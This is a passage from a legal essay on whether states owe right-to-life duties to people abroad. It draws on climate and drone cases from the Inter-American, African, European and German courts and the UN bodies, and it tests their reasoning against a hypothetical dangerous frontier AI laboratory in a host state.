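Chile and Colombia then asked the Inter-American Court of Human Rights directly about climate change. The court adopted its opinion, *Climate Emergency and Human Rights* (2025), or OC-32/25, in May 2025 and published it that July. On jurisdiction, it kept the causal link from 2017 and extended the test in two ways, which ELAW, an international network of environmental lawyers, describes with quotations.

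The first extension covers climate damage, which the court considers always cross-border because it does not stay within the territory of the state that helps to produce it. The second extension places people whose rights the damage violates under the jurisdiction of both the state where it originated and any state that "contributed" to it, if there is a causal link to the violation. The Committee on the Rights of the Child had taken a similar position four years earlier.

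The 2017 opinion is easiest to apply when harm has one state of origin, as when a canal in one country damages a fishing community in the next. The word "contributed" removes the difficulty of applying it to harm from several states. Frontier AI could resemble climate change in this way. If a company in one country trains a model and a company in another modifies it into something dangerous, M would want to hold both states answerable. But the court did not set a minimum contribution, so only the causal link limits the test, and every state contributes something to climate change. The judges also justified the extension by the way greenhouse gases physically spread. A model that never leaves the laboratory's servers does not spread in that way, so M would have to show that its danger does.

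The court addressed the opinion to all members of the Organization of American States, including Canada and the United States, according to Blackstone Chambers, a group of London barristers. It also called for a stricter level of care, which Celorio (2025), in *Advisory Opinion 32/25 on the Climate Emergency and Human Rights*, calls an "enhanced due diligence standard". But the court has endorsed the causal model twice without having to apply it to a government contesting the case.

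### The African texts

The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights contains no clause limiting its rights to people within a state's jurisdiction, so its interpreters have had more freedom than their counterparts elsewhere. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which monitors the charter, wrote about the lives of people abroad in its *General Comment No. 3 on the African Charter* (2015), two years before the Inter-American opinion.

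Under paragraph 14 of the comment, a state must respect the right to life of people outside its territory and also has "certain obligations" to protect it. The nature of these obligations depends on factors such as whether the state has power or control over the victim, the victim's rights, the territory or the perpetrator, and whether its own conduct could foreseeably lead to an unlawful death. Control over the perpetrator is the most useful factor for M, because H has no power over the people of M but has plenty over the laboratory. However, the word "perpetrator" fits a murderer better than a company that has an accident, and the commission did not spell out what the obligations are.

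Under paragraph 18, home states "should ensure accountability" when businesses domiciled in their territory commit or contribute to violations of the right to life abroad. M could use this after a disaster to demand an investigation or a trial in H. It gives less support to a demand that H inspect the laboratory beforehand.

The African commission's comment is not entirely independent of the UN Human Rights Committee's, so the two support each other less than if different people had arrived at the same idea separately. In its preface, the commission thanks Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, who later joined the UN committee. The African comment's phrase about control over "the victim's rights" is also very close to the UN comment's wording about power over a person's enjoyment of the right to life.

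The African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights, which can give binding judgments, took up the subject in Ligue Ivoirienne des Droits de l'Homme and others v. Côte d'Ivoire. The court's *Judgment Summary* (2023) gives the facts. In August 2006 the Probo Koala, a ship chartered by the trading company Trafigura, arrived in Abidjan with 528 cubic metres of highly toxic waste. The waste ended up at several sites around the city that had no means of treating it. Thousands of people went to health centres with nausea, rashes and nosebleeds, and seventeen died, according to the Ivorian authorities. The following year the government accepted 95 billion CFA francs from Trafigura's companies and gave up any right to sue them. Three human rights organisations brought the case ten years after the dumping.

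In paragraph 135 of the judgment, the judges repeated almost word for word the sentence in paragraph 22 of General Comment 36 about activities, including those of private companies, that endanger lives abroad. They cited only the comment itself as authority for it.

That sentence did not decide the case. The victims were all in Côte d'Ivoire, which lost because it had failed to keep the waste out and to limit its effects once it had arrived. The court did not have to decide whether the state that the waste came from owed the people of Abidjan anything. A lawyer for H would call the sentence *obiter dictum*, a remark made in passing that later judges are free to ignore. The sentence would still help M, because an international court has now read paragraph 22 into the right to life in its own treaty, and a government can no longer dismiss that paragraph as the view of one committee. But the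 ruling itself concerns the duty of the state where people are harmed, so it gives M's population no claim against H.

The African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights may soon have to address cross-border harm more directly. In May 2025 the Pan African Lawyers Union asked the court for an advisory opinion on what states must do about climate change. The court's *Advisory opinion* page still listed the request as pending in March 2026, and the judges are due to give their opinion in 2027, according to allAfrica's *Afrique* (2026).

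## Why have European courts not gone as far?

The European Court of Human Rights rejected the causal model in 2001, sixteen years before the Inter-American Court of Human Rights adopted it, and rejected it again in 2024. The European court accepts that a state can have jurisdiction abroad, but normally only if the state controls an area there or its agents control particular people. The judges have gradually widened what counts as control over a person, and in 2025 they applied the idea to civilians hit by long-range missiles. They have not applied it to people endangered by a private business in another country, as M's population is.

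### From Belgrade to Basra

On 23 April 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, a missile hit the headquarters of Serbian state television in Belgrade and killed sixteen people. One survivor and relatives of some of the dead brought a claim against the seventeen NATO members that were parties to the European Convention. They argued that a state that bombs people abroad controls them to that extent, and so owes them the rights that the bombing affects.

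In Banković v. Belgium, the Court found no jurisdiction. It reasoned that under a "cause-and-effect" notion, anyone harmed by a state's act anywhere in the world would be within that state's jurisdiction. It also held that states could not divide and tailor the Convention's rights to suit the circumstances, so a state owed a person either all of them or none. A state bombing Belgrade from the air could not secure rights such as fair trials and free elections there.

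In *Al-Skeini v. the United Kingdom* (2011), a case about six Iraqi civilians who died in Basra during the British occupation of 2003, the European Court of Human Rights did find jurisdiction. Britain had taken over powers that a government normally exercises, including responsibility for security in that part of Iraq, so its soldiers had authority and control over the civilians who died in their security operations. The Court also gave up the all-or-nothing rule. It confirmed in a climate case, *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others* (2024), that states may owe a person abroad only the rights relevant to that person's situation.

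That change removed one of the two main reasons for rejecting the causal model. If Britain can have to respect an Iraqi's right to life without having to give him free elections, a duty limited to not endangering foreigners' lives makes sense. The other reason, worry about how many people such a duty would cover, remained.

### Poison and missiles

In January 2021 the Court again considered killings from a distance in Georgia v. Russia (II), a case about the war of August 2008. It found that Russia had controlled parts of Georgia after the ceasefire of 12 August, but refused to find jurisdiction over the five days of fighting before the ceasefire. It reasoned that armies fighting for control in a "context of chaos" control neither the area nor the people in it. A state could therefore be held responsible under the Convention if its soldiers shot a prisoner, but not if they shelled a village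 during the fighting.

Later that year the Court decided Carter v. Russia, about Alexander Litvinenko, a former Russian security officer who died in London in 2006 after two men put radioactive polonium in his tea. Russia controlled no part of London and had not detained him. The Court still found jurisdiction, because Russian agents had carried out a planned killing at close quarters. It reasoned that a state must not commit violations in another member state that it could not commit at home.

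The distinction between close and distant killing became harder to defend after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia covered events from 11 May 2014 to 16 September 2022, when Russia ceased to be bound by the Convention, according to the Council of Europe's *The ECHR holds Russia accountable for widespread abuses of human rights*. The July 2025 judgment found that Russia had effective control over the two self-proclaimed republics in Donetsk and Luhansk, the American Society of International Law reported. The finding also covered Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, which a missile brought down there in 2014 with 298 people on board. Most of them were Dutch, and their only link with Russia was that they were flying over territory it controlled.

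The Court applied the personal model to the bombardment of the rest of Ukraine. Russia had planned its attacks to take control of the country and its people, which the judges considered quite unlike the chaos of 2008. They therefore held that the people it hit were under its authority and control. Strasbourg Observers (2025), a blog on the Court's work, called this a "watershed moment" and endorsed criticism of the 2021 ruling in Georgia v. Russia (II).

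These judgments would help M if H's armed forces attacked it with an AI system. They would help little against a private laboratory, because in each case the state's own agents, or forces it controlled, caused the harm or controlled the area where it happened. Within its own territory, a state must also protect people from dangers created by private parties, as the court held in Cannavacciuolo v. Italy, a 2025 judgment on illegal waste dumping near Naples.

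M's people could have a narrower claim after a disaster. If a state opens a criminal investigation into a death abroad, the Court may hold that the state owes the victim's relatives an effective investigation. So if a prosecutor in H investigated the laboratory, the relatives could come within H's jurisdiction, but only for the investigation. This duty would come too late to prevent the deaths, and it might discourage H from investigating at all.

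### The Portuguese climate case

In Duarte Agostinho, the Court considered private activities with effects abroad. In September 2020 six young Portuguese people, born between 1999 and 2012, brought a claim against Portugal and 32 other states over climate change. Wildfires in 2017 had killed more than sixty people within an hour's drive of where four of them lived. None of the six was injured, but ash covered one family's garden, and smoke kept one boy out of school for several days. They feared worse heat and fires during their lives. They relied mainly on their rights to life, to private and family life, and to freedom from ill-treatment.

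Nobody disputed that they were under Portugal's jurisdiction. The difficulty was their claim against the others, which had fallen to 31 by the time of the decision because the applicants had withdrawn their complaint against Ukraine. They conceded that their case fitted none of the recognised grounds for jurisdiction abroad. They argued instead that there was a sufficient connection between them and each state, which the Court should assess by looking at several factors together:

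- Each state controlled the emissions from its territory, and through them the applicants' "Convention interests", meaning the interests that the Convention's rights protect.
- Each state's emissions contributed materially to the danger.
- Governments had known about the effects for decades.
- Portugal could not protect the applicants by acting alone.

The applicants denied that this was simply the cause-and-effect notion of jurisdiction from Banković. They argued that it could be limited, because they asserted only a duty to regulate emissions and the Court could confine jurisdiction to people living in states party to the Convention.

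The governments replied that the argument was the wrong way round, because a court must find that a state has jurisdiction before it can ask whether the state is responsible. They also pointed out that the respondent states together produced less than 15% of global emissions, so even a complete victory would leave the rest outside the Court's reach. They added that the applicants still had some protection because they could sue Portugal.

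The European Court of Human Rights accepted much of the applicants' description of the problem. It agreed that states have ultimate control over the public and private activities on their territory that produce greenhouse gases, and that those activities have a certain causal relationship with harm to people abroad, who have no part in the emitting state's democratic process. It also called climate change "truly existential" for humankind. But it held that none of this justified creating a new ground of jurisdiction.

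Part of the Court's reasoning was that it had to decide whether the Convention applied before considering what duties it might impose. Those duties could not be a reason for finding that it applied, however grave the danger. The Court drew on M.N. v. Belgium, about Syrians who had applied for visas at a Belgian embassy, where it had held that a state does not acquire jurisdiction over people abroad merely because its decisions affect them. It also drew on H.F. v. France, about French women and children in camps in Syria, where it had held that being the only state able to help was not enough for jurisdiction over the ill-treatment they suffered there. M relies on this same ground when it argues that only H can inspect the laboratory.

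The judges then rejected control over interests as a test of jurisdiction. Except when state agents kill intentionally, the judges required control over "the person himself or herself". This conflicts with General Comment 36, in which the UN Human Rights Committee asks whether a state has power over a person's enjoyment of the right to life. The people of M could therefore be under H's jurisdiction according to the Committee but not according to the Court.

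Finally, the Court feared that states' duties would have no limit, since almost anyone in the world harmed by climate change could come under the jurisdiction of any party to the Convention. Emissions come from ordinary activities such as housing, transport and farming, and cause harm through a long and unpredictable chain of effects. States could not know in advance to whom they owed duties, and the Convention would become a "global climate-change treaty". The applicants proposed stopping these duties at the borders of the Convention states, but the judges considered this artificial because greenhouse gases cross those borders.

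They saw no gap in protection either, because each state must answer to its own residents for its share of the problem. On the same day, the same judges found in Verein KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland that Switzerland had done too little to protect its residents from climate change. People abroad benefit whenever a state's own residents force it to cut emissions. Residents' claims could also protect foreigners from some AI risks, because a pathogen that escaped from a laboratory would threaten H's population as well as M's. They would not help against a danger that fell only on foreigners, like that from the dam just upstream of the border.

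The complaint against Portugal failed as well, because the applicants had not first gone to the Portuguese courts.

### How the Court dealt with the other bodies

The applicants relied on the Inter-American Court's 2017 opinion and on Sacchi, a complaint by sixteen children to the Committee on the Rights of the Child. The European Court of Human Rights said that both used "a different notion of jurisdiction", which its own case law had not recognised, and that other bodies' readings of similar treaties did not bind it. It did not say that those readings were wrong, or explain in any detail why the Convention should be read differently.

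The Inter-American Court's 2017 opinion treated the no-harm rule in environmental law as a step towards human rights jurisdiction, but the European judges drew the opposite conclusion from the same kind of material. The climate convention and the International Law Commission's articles on hazardous activities describe an activity under one state's jurisdiction that causes harm under another's. The European judges therefore reasoned that the victims remain under the jurisdiction of the state where they live. This is a fair reading of the texts, but they regulate dealings between states and were not written to settle who owes human rights duties to whom.

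Cheng (2025), in *Extraterritorial Human Rights Obligations and Causation in Climate Change Litigation*, compares the decision with Sacchi and asks whether causation belongs in the test for jurisdiction. Courts usually consider causation when they decide whether a state is responsible for a harm. If it also decides jurisdiction, claimants have to argue much of their case at the jurisdiction stage, as in Sacchi, and jurisdiction becomes hard to distinguish from responsibility.

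Ibrahim (2024) asked in the subtitle of *Extraterritorial Human Rights and Climate Change at the ECtHR* whether the decision was "the end of the road" for such claims. For climate change it probably is, at least for now. But the Court expressly left aside "more localised transboundary environmental harm" and contrasted emissions with dangerous activities at specific installations. A claim over a cracked dam or a leaking chemical plant might therefore succeed where the Portuguese applicants failed, and M's lawyers would compare the laboratory to such a site. They would still have to overcome the Court's general statement that jurisdiction requires control over the person.

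### Does causing harm create a human rights duty?

The Court's reasons were mostly practical, but its demand for control over the person also fits a theory of what human rights are. The legal theorist Besson holds that jurisdiction triggers human rights duties, which a state owes to people over whom it has political and legal authority. Everyone, including foreign governments, has a moral duty not to kill strangers. On this view, human rights add to that duty by setting the terms on which an institution may rule people.

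H tells its residents what they may build, taxes them and punishes disobedience, and in return it must treat them as equals and protect them. It gives no orders to the people of M. If H carelessly lets the laboratory kill them, it wrongs them seriously, but in the way a negligent neighbour would. The proper response would be a claim for compensation or a complaint by M's government under the no-harm rule.

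The authority theory has trouble accounting for drone strikes. A pilot who kills a man in M gives him no orders, so on a strict version of the theory a state violates human rights if it governs a foreign town brutally, but not if it only bombs the town. A defender of the theory could answer that deliberately using force on a person also subjects him to the state's power, and the European Court's recent case law is close to this position. But this answer does not cover accidents, and it fits an accident in a private laboratory even less well, since H itself did nothing to anyone.

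The rival theory, the causal model, starts from the people who hold the rights. Müller, in *States, Human Rights, and Distant Strangers* (2024), stresses that human rights belong to all individuals simply because they are human. She notes that constitutions traditionally protected a state's own citizens, and that after 1945 international law extended protection to everyone living on the state's territory. A supporter of the causal model can argue that limiting protection to residents is no more justified than limiting it to citizens was.

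Müller devotes much of the book to answering "statists", who think that distant strangers cannot make the same claims on a state as its own members. One of their arguments appeals to self-government, because H's voters lose some control over their own laws if foreigners can hold H to duties those voters never accepted. The people of M can also appeal to self-government, since they have no say in H's decisions about the laboratory, which may determine whether they live.

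But universal rights alone do not show which government must protect M's people. If the duty depends on causing harm, H can reply that the laboratory caused it. If the capacity to prevent harm is enough, any rich state has a duty to save every foreigner it could save, a kind of argument that failed in H.F. v. France. Milanovic takes a middle position, in which a state must respect rights everywhere but must protect people from others only where it controls territory. This leaves M's claim uncertain, because H controls the territory where the laboratory is but not the territory where the victims are.

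The best argument for M combines causation with political authority over the source of the danger. H claims the exclusive right to govern the land on which the laboratory stands. M may not send inspectors there, and it would break international law if it tried to shut the laboratory down by force. A state that keeps everyone else from dealing with a danger has a special reason to deal with it, so H has a duty that other rich and capable states do not share. The argument doesn't prove that this is a human rights duty, because supporters of the authority theory could accept all of it and still call the duty one of good neighbours. But on their view M's people would have no claim of their own.

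### Would every state be answerable to everyone?

Supporters of the causal model reply that a state has a duty only if it controls the source of the harm and can foresee the harm, and that the duty requires only reasonable care. Some of these limits restrict the duty more than others.

Requiring control excludes very little, at least under the broad standard the Committee on the Rights of the Child used in Sacchi. Requiring foreseeability excludes freak accidents, but governments can easily foresee the effects abroad of many ordinary policies. H's health ministry knows that if it hires nurses from a poor country, some patients there will die who would otherwise have lived. The UN Human Rights Committee's requirement that the harm be direct would probably exclude this case, but the Inter-American Court has no such requirement.

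Reasonable care limits what a state must do, but judges consider it only after they have found jurisdiction, so it cannot limit jurisdiction itself. A government could win every case and still have to defend its farming policy in court every year. The European Court's concern about uncertainty is therefore real, at least for emissions. Müller treats overburdening as a question of whether such duties are practical, alongside enforcement and whether courts can decide such cases.

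The objection is weaker than it sounds, because the burden on H depends on how many activities it must supervise, not how many people it must protect. Inspecting a chemical plant near the border costs H the same whether a thousand people live downwind or ten million. H would be burdened if it had to justify everything that happens on its territory, and a duty covering climate change would come close to requiring that, since almost every activity produces some emissions. But a duty to supervise a few dangerous installations would not be a great burden, even if H owed it to the whole world.

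Frontier AI has features of both. Only a few companies develop it, and H could easily list them, so supervising them would be manageable. But the possible harms are as widespread as those of climate change, and may come about through a chain of events that nobody can predict. A court worried about the burden on governments would find the duty acceptable, but one worried about unpredictable victims might not.

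### The German judgment on Ramstein

National courts can also apply their own constitutions, and in July 2025 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court accepted that the right to life in the German Basic Law may require Germany to protect foreigners abroad. The case concerned Ramstein, an American air base in south-western Germany where a relay station passes on satellite signals for drones. Frau and Brunner (2026), in *Drohneneinsatz Ramstein*, a note on the judgment, recount that American forces told the German defence ministry about the station in 2010 and 2011, including that they would also use it to steer armed drones abroad, and that Germany did not object.

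In August 2012 an American drone killed relatives of the complainants in their home village in Yemen. The complainants sued Germany in 2014, asking the courts to make the government stop the use of Ramstein air base for such strikes. An administrative court in Cologne dismissed the case. In 2019 a higher court in Münster partly agreed with the complainants and ordered Germany to satisfy itself that drone operations in Yemen that used Ramstein complied with international law. The Federal Administrative Court overturned that order in 2020, and the complainants took the case to the Constitutional Court.

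The constitutional judges started from Germany's general mandate to help preserve basic human rights and the core rules of humanitarian law (the law of war), even in matters that involve other countries. This mandate can become a concrete duty to protect particular people. The Basic Law does not limit that duty to Germans or residents, and the duty can apply even when the danger comes from another state. Verfassungsblog's *Keine Sache der Exekutive* (2025) notes that the Court had never before accepted this possibility in a case where both the victims and the harm were abroad.

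According to Frau and Brunner, a concrete duty concerning another state's conduct depends on two conditions:

- **A sufficient connection with German public authority.** The courts assess this on all the facts, and there must be a specific German contribution of some weight.
- **A serious danger of systematic violations.** There must be weighty indications that the other state systematically breaks the rules of humanitarian law or human rights that protect life. A mere possibility is not enough.

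In judging the danger, courts must give considerable weight to the legal views of the German authorities responsible for foreign and security policy, as long as those views are defensible.

The complaint failed because the judges did not find a danger of systematic violations. They could not establish that the United States used unjustifiable criteria to distinguish military targets from civilians, according to DW, the German international broadcaster. They therefore left open whether Ramstein was a sufficient connection, according to *Germany Dismisses Key Drone Surveillance Legal Challenge*, a report by the local news outlet osna.fm. That question was of most interest to other countries because it concerns how much a host state must contribute to a danger before it is responsible for it.

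The German approach suits M better than the European Court's, because the judges looked for a connection between Germany and the danger and did not ask whether Germany controlled the victims. A laboratory in Germany would also be easier to regulate than an American air base. But the judges wrote the requirement of systematic violations for another state's conduct, and it fits poorly with an accident at a private company. Frau and Brunner mention an earlier decision that may fit better, in which the same court held in 2021 that the state's general mandate can become a concrete duty to protect users of computer systems from third parties once the state learns of a security flaw. By analogy, Germany's duty might begin when its officials learn of a specific danger in the laboratory's model.

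The courts' deference to the government would be a serious obstacle. A Verfassungsblog commentator thought the Ramstein judges had missed a chance to give Germany's commitment to international law "teeth" by letting courts fully review the government's position. ECCHR, the human rights group that supported the complainants, accused the court in *No responsibility, no consequences* (2025) of failing to "send a strong signal". A German government that wanted to keep a successful AI developer would have a strong incentive to judge the danger small. It is uncertain how much weight courts would give that judgment, since the Ramstein rule concerns the government's legal opinion of another state's conduct, and whether an AI model is safe is largely a technical question.

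## Which states that host frontier AI are bound by these duties?

Most frontier AI developers work in the United States or China, and a few work in Britain and France. Of these four states, only France has both joined the Covenant and allowed individuals to complain to the UN Human Rights Committee.

| Host state | The Covenant | Other treaties on the right to life | Individual complaints under these treaties | Stated position on duties abroad |
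|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Party since 1992 | None; signed the American Convention but did not ratify it | None | The Covenant applies only on a state's own territory |
| China | Signed in 1998, not ratified | Convention on the Rights of the Child | None | Has not had to take one under the Covenant |
| United Kingdom | Party since 1976 | European Convention; Convention on the Rights of the Child | European Court | Denied jurisdiction over the Portuguese climate applicants |
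| France | Party since 1980 | European Convention; Convention on the Rights of the Child | European Court, UN Human Rights Committee, Committee on the Rights of the Child | Denied jurisdiction over the Portuguese climate applicants |

### The American reading of the Covenant

The Covenant is one of only three key human rights treaties that the United States has ratified, according to *The U.S. Touts Itself as a Global Leader in Human Rights* (Dakwar and Elessawy, 2023). The American government has never denied that it owes the Covenant's rights to people on American soil, but it disagrees with the UN Human Rights Committee about whether it owes them to people elsewhere.

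In 1995 Conrad Harper, then the State Department's legal adviser, told the Committee that the phrase "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction" in Article 2(1) was a "dual requirement", meaning that a person must meet both conditions. If American agents detain a man in another country, he is subject to American jurisdiction but is not on American territory, so on this reading the Covenant does not protect him, even from torture. In 2005 the US government called this reading "inescapable".

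The drafting history gives it some support. At the start of 1950 the draft covered everyone within a state's jurisdiction. Eleanor Roosevelt, who chaired the UN commission that wrote the Covenant, proposed adding the reference to territory because she feared that the United States might otherwise have to pass laws for people in occupied Germany, Austria and Japan. The commission adopted her amendment by eight votes to two, with five abstentions. Other governments tried and failed to delete the reference in 1952 and 1963. Roosevelt also opposed a Greek proposal to cover people "either" in the territory "or" under the jurisdiction, which suggests she meant "and" literally.

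Harold Koh, the US State Department's legal adviser under President Obama, nevertheless concluded in his *Memorandum Opinion on the Geographic Scope of the International Covenant* (2010) that the reading was "no longer tenable". Most of his reasons concern the two verbs in Article 2(1), to "respect" and to "ensure". When Roosevelt proposed her amendment, the draft contained only "ensure". France and Lebanon had "respect" added afterwards. Koh also pointed out that in ordinary English one ensures rights *to* people but does not respect rights *to* people, so the words about territory belong grammatically with "ensure" alone. The French and Spanish texts have the same structure.

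He had other arguments against a strictly territorial Covenant. Article 12 gives people freedom of movement "within that territory", and those words would be superfluous if the whole treaty applied only within a state's territory. The Optional Protocol lets people complain if they are subject to a state's jurisdiction, without mentioning territory. A strictly territorial reading would also let a government torture its own citizens once they had crossed the border.

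Koh concluded that a state must respect people's rights wherever it has authority or effective control over the person or the situation, but must ensure the rights only of people who are both on its territory and subject to its jurisdiction. Critics of the American position often cite his memorandum, but even on his reading M's people would have no claim over a private laboratory in the United States, because such a claim depends on the duty to ensure.

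M's lawyers could still use Koh's reasoning. Koh thought the drafters wanted to spare states from legislating for people who lived under another government, since the two sets of laws would conflict. The delegates he quotes were talking about occupied countries, leased territory and citizens living abroad. A safety rule for a laboratory in California would not conflict with M's law, so the reason for the territorial limit does not apply to it, even if the wording does. Koh also noticed that the United States had seemed to assume it could violate the Covenant by acting at home against someone abroad, for example by trying him unfairly in his absence. He could not see how this fitted the official reading. This point only partly supports M's case, because a trial is the state's own act.

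The government did not adopt Koh's view, although Just Security, an online forum on national security law, argued that the memorandum had already affected how the United States reported to the Committee. At the October 2023 review, the official position was still territorial. In its *Concluding observations on the fifth periodic report of the United States* (2023), the UN Human Rights Committee regretted this, repeated its earlier advice that the government review its position, and asked it to consider joining the Optional Protocols. The Committee's demand on territorial scope was fairly modest. Relying on the 2004 comment, it insisted that the Covenant covers the conduct of American "authorities or agents" towards people under American jurisdiction, wherever that conduct takes place. It did not mention private companies in that passage.

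Neither the American reading nor the country's treaty status appears to have changed in 2025 or 2026. The Covenant has no withdrawal clause, and the Committee has maintained since 1997 that no party can leave. But US cooperation has worsened. In November 2026 the United States was about to become the first country to refuse a review by the Human Rights Council. CBS News' *U.S. set to become first nation to refuse a U.N. Human Rights* (2026) quoted a State Department spokesperson calling the Council "irredeemable". The Council is a body of states whose review is separate from the Committee's, so the refusal does not change the United States' duties under the Covenant.

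American practice at sea is better evidence of how the government would receive a claim from M. *Human rights situation in extraterritorial security operations* (Saul, 2026) reports that American forces had attacked an estimated 45 vessels on the high seas since September 2025 for allegedly carrying drugs, and had killed at least 151 people. Saul, the UN's special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, told the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights that the attacks were incompatible with international law. A government that carries out such attacks is unlikely to concede that it must protect foreigners from an American company.

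### What the International Court of Justice has decided

The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, has rejected the strictly territorial reading three times. In its 2004 advisory opinion on the wall Israel built in the Occupied Palestinian Territory, it found that the Covenant applies when a state exercises jurisdiction outside its own territory. It repeated this in a 2005 judgment on Uganda's military activities in the Congo and in a 2024 advisory opinion on Israel's conduct in the occupied territory.

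The judges drew a similar conclusion to Koh's from the same drafting history, but did not separate the duty to respect from the duty to ensure. They thought the drafters had only wanted to stop people living abroad from claiming rights against their state of origin when those rights fall within the competence of the state where they live. H's lawyers could use this against M, since protecting the people of M normally falls within the competence of M's government. M would answer that its government has no power over the laboratory, so the protection its people need is outside its competence.

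All three rulings concerned states with soldiers on foreign soil. The climate opinion of July 2025 gave the Court a chance to go beyond such cases. The UN General Assembly had asked it what states must do about greenhouse gas emissions, with particular regard to the Covenant. Nearly 100 states took part, according to *The ICJ's Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (Tigre, Bönnemann and De Spiegeleir, 2025). By then the European Court had refused to treat control over emissions as jurisdiction over the people they harm.

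The International Court of Justice left open whether control over a source of harm is enough to establish jurisdiction. In paragraphs 394 to 402, it restated its earlier findings and held that it "need not determine the specific circumstances" in which a state exercises jurisdiction abroad, because the answer depends on the wording of each treaty. Völkerrechtsblog's *A Right to a Clean, Healthy and Sustainable Environment* (2025) contrasts this approach with the European Court's.

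Both sides could quote the opinion. M would point to the next paragraph, where the Court concluded that human rights law requires states to protect the climate system, possibly by regulating private actors. H would reply that the Court did not identify the people to whom a state owes this. The Court also did not consider what follows when a state violates human rights, as Papadaki observes in *In a general manner*, a reflection written a year later. Papadaki also quotes Judge Tomka's complaint that oracular brevity in a passage on sinking island states may have helped the judges reach a unanimous opinion. The same may be true of the paragraphs on jurisdiction.

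The Court insists on reading each treaty separately. This does help M in one way, because the European Court's restrictive view of the European Convention then does not settle what the Covenant requires.

### Britain and France

This matters most for Britain and France, which are parties to both treaties. If the laboratory is in London, M's people could apply to the European Court, but would probably lose on jurisdiction. They would have a better argument under the Covenant, based on paragraph 22 of General Comment 36. But Britain has not accepted individual complaints under the Covenant, so the Committee could raise the matter only in its periodic review of the country.

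If the laboratory were in Paris, they could make the same argument in a complaint to the UN Human Rights Committee, although the Committee's findings do not bind France as a judgment does. The children among them could complain to the Committee on the Rights of the Child, which adopted the causal model in Sacchi.

Winning in the European Court would not give France a defence before either committee. Article 53 of the European Convention provides that nothing in it limits rights that a state has promised under another agreement. So France could well owe M's people a duty under one treaty and none under the other. In practice, a government will give more weight to the court that can order it to pay compensation.

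British officials have long doubted duties of this kind. In the 1963 debate on the Covenant, the British delegate found the wording of Article 2(1) "entirely acceptable", because a state could hardly take on responsibilities towards people outside its territory and jurisdiction "over whom it therefore had no authority". The argument made good sense for, say, Britons living in Argentina, and it is still Britain's best reply to M. It is less convincing when the danger is in London and Britain has the authority to remove it.

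### China's signature

China signed the Covenant in 1998 but has not ratified it, so it is not a party. Its signature still creates a limited duty under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. A state that has signed a treaty must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. The International Court of Justice applied this rule in its climate opinion to a recent agreement on marine life in the high seas that had not yet entered into force.

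The rule bars a signatory from defeating a treaty's purpose before joining it, but does not require the signatory to carry the treaty out. If China repealed its laws against murder, other governments could plausibly accuse it of defeating the Covenant's purpose. Letting a company run a badly supervised test falls far short of that. Hong Kong and Macau are an exception, because the Covenant already applied there under British and Portuguese rule and China agreed that it would continue to. A laboratory in Hong Kong could therefore raise a Covenant question that the same laboratory in Shenzhen would not.

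M has a better treaty argument against China, at least on behalf of M's own children. China ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child in 1992. Article 6 recognises every child's inherent right to life, and Article 2 extends the treaty's rights to each child within a state's jurisdiction without mentioning territory. China attached a reservation to Article 6, but it concerns family planning. If the Committee on the Rights of the Child followed its reasoning in Sacchi, a child in M could be under China's jurisdiction even if her parents had no treaty claim. She could not file a complaint, because China has not accepted the complaints procedure, but the Committee could question China about the laboratory in its regular review. The argument does not work against the United States, which never ratified the treaty.

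### The right to life as customary law

Customary international law consists of rules that states generally follow because they believe the law requires it. Custom binds even states that have joined no treaty on the subject. The ban on arbitrary killing is clearly one of these rules, and many lawyers regard it as a peremptory norm, which no state can opt out of, even by treaty. China is therefore bound not to kill foreigners arbitrarily, even if it never ratifies the Covenant.

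Customary human rights law has no clause like Article 2(1) of the Covenant limiting it to a state's own territory. The International Court of Justice noted in 2025 that human rights treaties and customary law are distinct in scope, so a narrow reading of the Covenant does not automatically narrow the customary rule. Some of the best evidence that the customary rule applies abroad comes from the United States. Just Security quotes the American military's 2018 *Operational Law Handbook*, which says that fundamental customary human rights law "binds a State's forces during all operations", inside and outside the state's territory. The handbook includes murder among the prohibitions that allow no exceptions. The State Department has also condemned other governments for human rights violations abroad, including the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, Iraq in Kuwait, and more recently Russia in Ukraine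 and Syria, which implies that human rights law applies outside a state's own territory.

Nearly all of this practice concerns what soldiers and officials do, which is a problem for M. The American example closest to M's situation is a complaint that Iran "materially contributed" to abuses in Syria by supporting the Syrian government and allied militias, and even there Iran was actively helping. To show that custom requires China or the United States to supervise a private laboratory for the sake of people in M, M's lawyers would need examples of governments that regulate companies to protect foreigners and believe that human rights law obliges them to do so. Such examples are hard to find, and Canada argued the opposite in Yassin. The customary right to life is therefore a weak objection to a host state that fails to inspect private laboratories, though a strong one to a state that kills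 people abroad.

M has a stronger claim under the no-harm rule. The International Court of Justice confirmed that the customary duty to prevent significant environmental harm binds every state, including those outside the climate treaties. A state that fails to exercise due diligence commits a wrongful act. The duty therefore still binds the United States, although it has left the Paris Agreement. Foster (2025) made this point in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, before the withdrawal took effect. Papadaki adds that the Court treated the duty to protect commons such as the atmosphere as owed to all states, so a government can invoke it without having been injured, if a court has jurisdiction over the dispute. But M's people could not invoke it themselves. The Court was also writing about environmental damage, so M would first have to show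 that the rule covers dangers from software.

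## How certain must a future danger be before the right to life is engaged?

Even if a court accepts that the people of M are under H's jurisdiction, H can argue that nothing has happened to them. The laboratory may run a hundred tests without an accident, and a complaint about the next one concerns deaths that may never occur.

H can object on procedural grounds that the danger is too uncertain, because international bodies usually hear complaints only from victims. It can also argue on the merits that a danger this uncertain does not oblige a government to act. M's answer on the merits is helped by paragraph 7 of General Comment 36, under which a state can violate the right to life even if no one dies. That paragraph helps much less with the procedural obstacle, which has stopped most complaints to the UN Human Rights Committee about disasters that have not happened.

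### Complaints about nuclear dangers

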